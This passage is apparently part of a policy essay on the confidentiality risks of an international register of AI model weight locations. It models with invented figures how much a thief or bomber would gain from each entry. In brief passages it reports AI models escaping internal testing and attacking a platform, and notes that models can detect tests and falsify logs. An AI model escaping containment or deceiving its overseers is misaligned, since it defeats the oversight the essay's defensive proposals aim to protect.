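- security features inside AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors such as power meters;
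- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

Chip features could provide the most direct evidence of where a model is, because the software that controls a chip also controls what is in its memory. But the researchers' list of unsolved problems includes verifying "model and data locations" when an operator tries to disguise them. For now, an operator could declare where the weights were, but an agency could not confirm this from the chips alone. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information and centralise information and power.

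Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven included a register of chip locations. Their list of policy types has no entry for the location of weights.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would create a chip register. Each country would report every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each entry would give the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they are connected. Countries would submit the first register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days, and moving chips would require 14 days' notice.

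A register of AI chip locations reveals part of what a register of weight locations would. A large model can run only where there are enough chips, so the chip register narrows down where working copies could be. It does not reveal backups, which can be kept on storage devices with no AI chips nearby.

The draft treaty would also let the agency ask for saved copies of the models whose training it monitors, including the finished model. The agency would then hold weights itself, so a complete register would have to include the agency's own storage. The IAEA takes samples of a state's uranium but does not need to keep enough to make a bomb. The models would be fairly small, because the draft bans training above a limit that some near-leading models of 2025 already exceeded. Better training methods could still make a model of that size worth stealing.

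Newer work focuses on verification equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a way that both sides could trust. The device is meant to provide evidence of how the computers are used, but its record of outgoing traffic might also show a copy of the weights leaving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such methods and finds that those best suited to a treaty mostly need more research or are still speculative. A weight register set up soon would therefore depend mainly on what developers declared and what inspectors saw on visits.

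### From the developer's name to the storage system

None of these proposals lists what a weight register would contain, so the entries below are a reconstruction of what an agency might ask for. The developer, Northlake, is invented.

| Entry | Example | Use to an inspector | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Northlake | Knows whom to question | Very little, since companies advertise their models |
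| Site | A data centre and its address | Can visit | Can bomb the building or break into it |
| Cluster | The second group of chips in Hall B | Can check the chips that run the model | Can ignore the rest of the site |
| Storage system | A named set of drives | Can check that the file is the declared model | Can go straight to the weights |
| Number of copies | Three, one of them a backup | Can notice an extra copy | Can tell how many he would have to destroy |
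| Custodian | The engineer in charge of the drives | Can interview her | Can bribe, threaten or impersonate her |

A register may not need the most detailed entries. To check that Northlake keeps its weights at a few monitored sites, an agency needs to know the sites and the number of copies. Its inspectors could learn the names of the drives on site.

### What a thief would gain from each entry

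Suppose Northlake has 12 sites, each with 5 clusters, and each cluster has 4 storage systems. That makes 240 systems, and the weights are on three of them, at three different sites. An attacker has got into the company's network but does not know which systems hold the weights, so he breaks into one after another in random order. With *k* copies among *N* systems, the average number he has to try is

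$$\frac{N+1}{k+1}=\frac{241}{4}\approx 60$$

Each attempt might also set off an alarm. If the chance is 5 per cent, the probability that he gets through *j* systems unnoticed is 0.95 to the power *j*. Averaging over all the places in his search where he might first find a copy gives the last column:

| What the attacker knows | Systems to search | Average number tried | Chance of reaching a copy unnoticed |
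|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 240 | 60 | 20% |
| One site that holds a copy | 20 | 10.5 | 61% |
| The cluster | 4 | 2.5 | 88% |
| The storage system | 1 | 1 | 95% |

Much of the gain comes from learning which sites hold a copy of the weights, rather than from learning their addresses. All 12 addresses could be on public maps without anyone outside Northlake knowing which three buildings held a copy.

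An attacker gains less from the register when a model runs in many places. If Northlake kept one copy at every site, an attacker without the register would need about 19 attempts on average, and naming a site would reduce this only to 10.5. Scher and Thiergart's advice to keep weights in a few places therefore leaves fewer places to guard but makes a list of those places more valuable to an attacker.

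A competent intruder would narrow the search by reading internal documents and watching which systems exchanged the most data, so the register would probably save less work than the table suggests.

The second invented example concerns aggregation, which the IAEA's draft guidance treats as a risk in nuclear records. Suppose the register covers ten developers. An attack on any of nine has a 5 per cent chance of success, and an attack on the tenth has a 40 per cent chance. An attacker who picks one at random succeeds with probability

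$$\frac{9\times 0.05+0.40}{10}=0.085$$

or 8.5 per cent. If the register lets him identify the weak developer, his chance rises to 40 per cent. The register would not list these percentages, but it might show that one company had left several copies with an outside contractor. An attacker with only that company's entry could not tell whether its arrangements were unusual.

The percentages are made up, but developers' security does vary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

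### Why the books would still balance

A thief cannot take uranium and also leave it in the vault, which is why nuclear accounting can expose him. Weights do not work this way. If someone copies one of Northlake's three files, a later count still finds three:

$$3+0-0-3=0$$

The theft at the hypothetical nuclear plant eventually showed up as missing material, but nothing goes missing when an employee copies weights. The same is true when a developer secretly makes a fourth copy for itself, which would be the AI equivalent of diversion. Counting copies can confirm that the declared ones are in place, but not that no others exist. An agency would have to detect the copying as it happened, perhaps by monitoring outgoing network traffic, or find the extra copy later through an informant or a search.

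The size of the file gives it some chance of doing so, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out. Take a model with a trillion weights and assume that each occupies one byte, so the whole file is 8 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 10 billion bits a second, the transfer takes

$$\frac{8\times 10^{12}}{10^{10}}=800\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 13 minutes. If the thief could use only a million bits a second, it would take about 93 days. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that it can answer text questions but not join in training a model with distant chips. The same limit would slow down a thief. It would do nothing about someone who walked out with a storage device.

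Copying at this speed also makes a register go out of date. An update every 90 days suits chips, which have to be moved physically. In 90 days the faster link could carry more than 9,000 copies of the invented model, and an inspector might arrive at a site that had deleted its copy the day after the last report. Northlake could report every change immediately, but the agency would then have a continuous record of where the weights were, which would also be the most useful record for a thief. Even an outdated register would be of some use to a thief, because companies replace storage systems less often than they move files.

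A bomb-maker needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so a small theft may not be enough, whereas one complete copy of a model's weights is as good as the original. Police who recover stolen uranium can weigh it to check whether any is missing and return it to the vault, but if they seize a stolen copy of a model, they cannot rule out that the thief has made others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the same problem with weights released on purpose, which the developer can no longer recall or correct.

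Weights are easier to control than uranium in a few respects. Every measurement of uranium has some error, but a hash can identify a weights file exactly. A hash is the same kind of short code that can reveal a change to a sealed declaration. Scher and Thiergart suggest using hashes to check that the model a developer deploys is the one evaluators tested. This works only on files that inspectors can reach, and a slightly altered copy would have a different hash.

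Encryption also helps, because an encrypted copy is useless without the key. Uranium cannot be protected this way. A register that listed the keys alongside the files would therefore be far more dangerous than one that listed only the files. A thief with a readable copy still needs enough chips to run it, which is one reason to track chips even if nobody can track every copy.

### A bomber needs only the address

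A thief stealing model weights over the internet, possibly from another country, has little use for the data centre's address. He wants the names of the storage systems and of the people with access to them.

An attacker would need only a data centre's address to disable it, because data centres are large buildings that depend on power and cooling. The attacker would not have to know which hall held the weights. Iran's complaint that declared locations can become targets would therefore apply even to a register that listed only addresses, although a thief would want much more detail.

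Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty, see this vulnerability as partly an advantage. They want chips in declared facilities partly because these are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", and they expect the prospect of such action to discourage violations. A government that signed would be giving the other parties information they might later use to shut down its data centres. It would have to trust them to do so only if it broke the agreement, and Iran's experience would make that trust harder.

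Bombing is a poor way to get rid of a model, however. If Northlake lost one site, it would still have two copies of its weights and could start again wherever it found enough chips. An attacker who wanted to erase the model would have to destroy all three copies. He could judge whether this was feasible from the number of copies, one of the register's more harmless-looking entries. An attacker who only wanted to slow Northlake down would target the chips, which are expensive to replace, and would not need the register for that.

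### How much the location really gives away

Some of this information is hardly secret. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. A data centre equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and they believe intelligence services could probably find one equivalent to 10,000. Security engineers also have a long-standing rule that a system should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works, so Northlake's defences should hold even if somebody learns the name of a drive.

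This is a good argument about large sites, but outsiders know who owns an AI chip much more often than they know which building it is in. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but had identified the facilities housing only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. Its search covered only large, visible facilities, and a government with its own satellites and informants would do better.

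Small sites are even harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably find data centres using more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues are unsure about detecting sites with 1,000 chips and expect difficulty below 100. A backup copy of the weights may need no AI chips. It could be on a few drives in an ordinary office, where a satellite would show nothing unusual, so a register would reveal the most about copies like these.

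The rule against relying on secrecy does not settle the matter either, because hiding the weights can still help Northlake. An intruder who has to search for them is easier to catch, as at a uranium store.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, accepts that data centre locations could be sensitive but argues that states have managed similar or worse concerns before. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

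The precedent is strongest for the addresses of large data centres. The superpowers exchanged their lists with each other, and the agreement on coordinates and site diagrams under the START I treaty of 1991 was classified, as Scher and colleagues note. Each side could also retaliate if the other attacked. A register open to dozens of governments would have more readers, and many of the countries in it would have no comparable deterrent. The locations of missile bases were also little help in stealing a warhead, which could not be done remotely, but the name of a storage system might be quite useful to someone trying to steal a model remotely.

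The threat from intruders grew in 2026. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped from internal testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack suggests that an intruder may no longer need a person at the keyboard for every system he tries, though it does not show that AI can steal closely guarded weights. This reduces one advantage of having the register, because an automated attacker might search 60 systems with little effort. But each search would still risk setting off an alarm, and the register would let him avoid most of those risks. The agency would face the same kind of attacker on its own network.

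According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. After the American elections of November 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin offered an opinion in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calling it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing weights from American companies. The lack of known thefts offers little reassurance, because a successful thief would copy the files and leave the originals in place.

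If someone stole the register, developers could move their weights to other drives, perhaps within hours, and make the most detailed entries useless, an advantage the owner of a uranium vault does not have. They could not move their data centres, and the custodians' names would stay known unless the companies gave the job to other people. A leak of Northlake's own records would force only one company to make these changes, whereas a leak of the agency's register would force every developer in it to make them at the same time, and none could start until the agency noticed the theft and told them.

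## Confidentiality rules for an AI agency that keeps such a register

Regulators in Europe and the United States ask AI developers how they protect their model weights, but none appears to keep a list of where the weights are. An international agency that kept one would need rules on who may see the list, what the agency's governing board may learn from it, and who is liable if it leaks. The IAEA has rules on most of these points, but they protect information supplied by states, whereas the weights of a closed model usually belong to a company.

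### What regulators collect now

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026 and first used them later that month. The Commission asked developers about their cybersecurity and how they protect their physical infrastructure, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the main question was how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. She later said about ten companies had received the safety questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that a company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million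 or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

None of these accounts mentions a request for the locations of weights. But the Commission has not published its questions, and a full answer about physical protection could easily name buildings.

Article 78 of the AI Act governs what the Commission does with the answers. The text, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work, must secure it against intruders, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The limit on requests resembles the IAEA's minimum-information rule. The deletion duty has no equivalent in the IAEA texts described earlier, but it would suit records of weight locations because old entries are of little use to an inspector.

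Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours secrecy over oversight because regulators may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define. In the Article itself, however, those words limit what authorities may request, not what they may disclose. The missing definition still matters for a register, because a developer could argue for years about whether the agency strictly needs to know which building holds a backup.

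Developers send their safety and security documents to the European Commission through a dedicated platform, EU SEND, which the Commission says keeps them confidential. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it runs a model there on its own computers, the model's weights will also be held on the Commission's premises.

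California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Reports of serious incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. Developers do not have to report where the weights are, so a break-in at the state's offices would expose less than one at an agency with a register.

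### Asking for less

Applied to weights, the IAEA's minimum-information rule would keep drive names and custodians out of the register. It could also keep out which sites hold the weights. For Northlake, the invented developer, naming the three sites that hold its weights would raise a thief's chance of reaching a copy unnoticed from 20 to 61 per cent. If the register instead listed all 12 sites where Northlake is allowed to keep weights, and inspectors found out on arrival which ones did, the thief's chance would stay at about 20 per cent. However, inspectors would visit some sites that hold no weights, and someone planning to bomb the sites would still get 12 addresses.

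The rule that the agency should collect only the minimum information it needs is weaker than it looks, because the minimum depends on what the agency has to verify. The IAEA needed far more information once governments asked it to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. An AI agency would face the same pressure to collect more the first time somebody found an undeclared copy.

Need-to-know access should work better for weights than for uranium, where analysts have to match one plant's shipments with another's receipts. Developers have less reason to send each other closed weights, so an agency could assign each analyst to one developer and lose little. A spy who recruited one analyst could not then compare ten companies to find the weakest. The agency would still need to check whether a file found at one company matches another company's model, but a computer can do this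 using only hashes, without showing anyone the locations.

The number of people involved could be small. The Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A need-to-know rule restrains employees, but an intruder who takes over a system administrator's account can open whatever the administrator can.

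### Who can release a secret, and who carries it away

Iran says the IAEA may never declassify a safeguards document without the consent of the state concerned. For model weights, it is unclear whose consent should count. Northlake might have its headquarters in one country and rent a data centre in another. If only governments hold the veto, either could release the company's secrets to help a domestic rival. Giving the company a veto would let it hide evidence of its own carelessness.

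EU law has a stronger and a weaker version of this rule, and both require agreement from or consultation with an authority, not the company that owns the secret. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, national regulators may not pass on information they exchange in confidence unless the authority that supplied it agrees first. Article 78 of the AI Act requires only prior consultation, and only for certain systems used by police, border and asylum authorities.

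A permanent veto also makes less sense for weights. A drive's name is useless to a thief once Northlake has wiped the drive, and nobody needs to steal a model that Northlake has published. The veto could therefore expire after a fixed period, except for the addresses of data centres still in use, which remain possible targets.

Staff who leave the agency would take fewer lasting secrets with them than a nuclear inspector does, because weights change location more often than vaults do. They would still remember how each company guards its weights and who looks after them. The IAEA's rule for former staff mentions governments, but an AI agency would have to worry at least as much about competing developers, because Northlake's rivals would want to hire the people qualified to inspect it. A waiting period before former staff could join a developer would help, though it would make recruiting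 harder. The agreement should also set a penalty for former employees who disclose secrets, which the IAEA rule that Iran quotes does not.

### How much the board should see

The IAEA's Board may receive specific facts when it needs them, which is how the United States, as a member, could read where Iran's uranium was. The same rule would be riskier for an AI agency, because its board would probably include governments whose intelligence services would like to steal the model weights.

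Baker and colleagues suggest that compliance tests should at first output only a yes or a no, and more only if the answer is unclear. They point out that a few kilobytes could already leak an algorithm, while a large model's weights may take terabytes. This is good protection for weights but poor protection for their location, which takes hardly any data to describe. Northlake has 240 storage systems. A board member who may ask "is there a copy in this half?" and then halve the group again needs at most eight questions to find one, because

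$$2^8 = 256 > 240$$

The board would therefore need a limit on the number and kind of questions, as well as on the length of each answer.

For most decisions, governors would need to know only which developer is involved, which rule it may have broken and how many copies are in doubt. They would need to know the site only when voting on an inspection there. If the developer disputes the evidence, a small panel of cleared experts could examine it and tell the board whether it supports the finding. Some governors would refuse to vote on evidence they had not seen, but the IAEA's experience suggests that showing it to them would be worse, since its confidential reports on Iran reached Reuters on the day it sent them out.

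If the agency announces that Northlake has an undeclared copy, thieves could learn that the copy is outside the monitored sites and perhaps badly guarded. It makes sense for the board alone to publish findings, to leave out the location, and to wait until Northlake has had a few days to secure the file. The agency's inspectors would have to be on site first, or Northlake could use those days to delete the evidence. The head of the agency should say nothing beyond the published text, to avoid a dispute like the one over Grossi's remarks in Washington.

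If the board decides whether to publish, a powerful member could block an embarrassing finding about its own companies. One remedy would be for the agency to publish findings automatically after a set period unless a majority of the board votes against it.

### When a party stops declaring

A government that expects an air raid may stop reporting, as Iran did in June 2025. The IAEA holds that the duty to declare continues regardless, and an AI agency would probably have to do the same, because an exception would invite every party to claim it was under threat. But the agency could accept a weaker form of declaration while the threat lasted. The government would send a hash of its current register, which would reveal nothing to an attacker, and open the register for checking once the danger had passed.

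That would preserve the declaration, but the agency would not know what happened during the gap. Copying leaves nothing missing, so a long gap would do more lasting damage to the agency's conclusions than it does at a uranium store.

Baker and colleagues write that a verifier with inconclusive evidence can ask for clarification, investigate one facility more closely, ask for more intrusive access, and in extreme cases demand that the party switch off some or all of its AI chips until the investigation is over. Such a pause assures other governments that nobody is using the declared chips to break the rules, but it does not rule out a copy on undeclared ones, and a government under attack is unlikely to agree to it. The agreement would do better to settle, before anyone knows who will need the exception, how long a sealed declaration can replace a readable one.

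### What the agency owes a developer after a leak

The speed of the agency's warning matters most, because Northlake cannot start moving its weights until it knows about the leak. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to have procedures for breaches but sets no deadline for telling the state. The AI agency should probably have to warn Northlake within hours, even if it only suspects a breach. The agency could also add a few false entries to the register, each pointing to a decoy drive that Northlake monitors. Anyone who tries to open a decoy has probably seen the register.

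Compensation would be harder to get. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, claims for damage are between the state and the agency, so Northlake would have to persuade its government to claim on its behalf, and then show that the thief had used information from the register and not from a careless employee. A commission like the chemical-weapons inspectorate's could hear the dispute, but only if the treaty let companies bring cases to it.

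The sums could also be far beyond an agency's means. Suppose that a model costs $500 million to develop, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a leak from the register leading to the theft of one. The expected loss is

$$0.01 \times \$500\ \text{million} = \$5\ \text{million a year}$$

or $500,000 for each of ten developers. They could afford that, but a fund that collected $5 million a year would take a century to save enough for one claim, so governments or insurers would have to guarantee it from the start. A cheaper scheme would pay each developer a fixed amount for moving its weights after any confirmed breach, without asking whether anyone had stolen them. Northlake would recover its direct costs quickly and bear the larger risk itself.

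### Three ways to keep the register

The agency does not have to hold the register in one place, or in readable form.

| Design | What a thief who breaks into the agency gets | What a cheating party can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Central register | Every developer's entries, which he can compare | Copies it never declared |
| Records kept and read at the developer's premises | Inspectors' notes, and the places where the records are | Undeclared copies, and changes to the records between visits |
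| Sealed entries opened by sampling | Codes he cannot read, and any opened entries still on file | Undeclared copies, and false entries that inspectors have not drawn |

A central register is the easiest to use, because analysts can compare entries from month to month and a party cannot change an earlier entry unnoticed. But the agency would have to protect the register better than most companies protect their own model weights, because a collection of every developer's entries would attract hostile governments. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for AI developers. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Defending against hostile governments requires the fourth or fifth.

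Keeping the records at Northlake creates almost no new secret, since Northlake has to know where its own weights are. Article 78 has a similar rule for police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own high-risk AI systems. Their technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it. However, the inspecting authority may also take a copy, and a few such requests would slowly rebuild a central file. Northlake could also edit a record before the inspectors arrive, but sending the agency a daily hash of its records would expose the change.

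Sealed entries give a thief least at the start. Suppose that Northlake seals one entry for each of its 240 storage systems, saying either "copy" or "no copy", and has hidden a fourth copy on a system marked "no copy". Each month the agency draws 24 entries at random and inspects those systems. If the hidden copy stays where it is, the chance of finding it within a year is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{12} \approx 0.72$$

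On average, the agency will have opened the same share of the register, 72 per cent, by then. Unless it deletes the entries after each check, anyone who steals its files in December will get most of what a central register would contain, though some of it will be out of date.

Northlake could move the hidden copy within minutes to a system the agency had not drawn. The draw would be useful only if inspectors were already in the building, or if network equipment held back large transfers from the moment of the draw. Baker and colleagues raise a related problem with sampling the data that a model processes: a party that learns which items are in the sample while still producing them can change its behaviour. A draw also cannot find a copy on a drive that has no entry in the register.

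A mixture of the three designs looks better than any one alone. The agency would hold a central list of the sites where each developer may keep weights, plus a daily hash of the detailed record. The record itself would stay with the developer, where inspectors could read it. A thief who stole the list from the agency would get addresses, most of which he could find elsewhere. A cheating developer could still hide an undeclared copy of the weights, as under every design here.

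### Hardware that reports only compliance

Some researchers hope that chips could confirm that a developer has kept the rules and reveal nothing else, which would make much of this unnecessary. In a simple version that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about its work.

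Location can be checked in a similar way. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove roughly where they are by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 km away. This might be enough to show that the chip is in the right country without revealing an exact address that someone could bomb. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can answer from an approved place while the chip is somewhere else.

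More ambitious designs are called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A separate security processor, sealed in the same tamper-resistant case as the AI chip, checks what the chip does and issues statements that outsiders can verify. In principle, it could confirm that Northlake's model runs only on approved chips without revealing which ones. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines what governments would need before trusting such a device. Existing commercial security chips mostly face weaker attackers than a state, and their makers rush them to market. Rival blocs could each supply one of two processors and require their outputs to match, so that neither bloc has to trust the other's processor.

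Theft is an especially hard test for this equipment. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one finished device in every thousand to look for tampering. If someone has compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A secret training project might need that many. But they also note that a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, and the chance of picking that device is 0.1 per cent.

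None of this is ready to replace a register. Some security features are already common in AI chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both built-in and attached devices until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of work, though they thought developers could design and test one version of the attached processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Even finished devices would not report on a backup stored on ordinary drives. The plan also needs a register of its own. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to record chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and that body would have to protect those records too.

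### Whether the IAEA is the right model

Belfield makes a good case for copying the IAEA. Training the largest models takes huge, expensive buildings full of chips, and inspectors could see the buildings and count the chips. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods under international export controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He admits that the case weakens if developers find ways to train with less computing power or to spread the work over many small sites.

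That argument applies to chips but not to weights, because an agency cannot detect a secret copy of the weights by balancing accounts.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, objects more broadly that oversight depends on the overseer being able to evaluate what it oversees, and recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. He argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this, so rules that force disclosure stop working for the most capable systems. He calls this pattern a hypothesis because it rests on one person's ratings of six cases, and the IAEA is among them only as an analogy.

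Rost's objection is serious for an agency that has to decide whether a model is safe. Keeping a register is simpler, because an inspector can check that the file on a drive has the declared hash without knowing what the model would do when run. The objection does apply to a register if Northlake's own AI systems keep the location records, since a model that can mislead its testers might also falsify a log. The records should therefore come from equipment that those systems cannot alter.

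Both objections are mainly about inspection, and an agency can adopt the IAEA's information rules without its method of inspection. It makes sense to ask for the minimum information, limit who reads it and report sparingly to a board whether the agency counts containers, checks hashes or relies on whistleblowers. None of these rules depends on being able to weigh the material, though they would need changes for private owners and for files that move in minutes.

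The confidentiality rules depend on parties having a reason to disclose anything at all. Belfield suggests that countries outside the system should not be allowed to import advanced chips. This would put much more pressure on a country that buys its chips abroad than on one that makes its own. Companies might need a separate reason to disclose, because Northlake's government would get the chips but Northlake would bear most of the loss if the register leaked.
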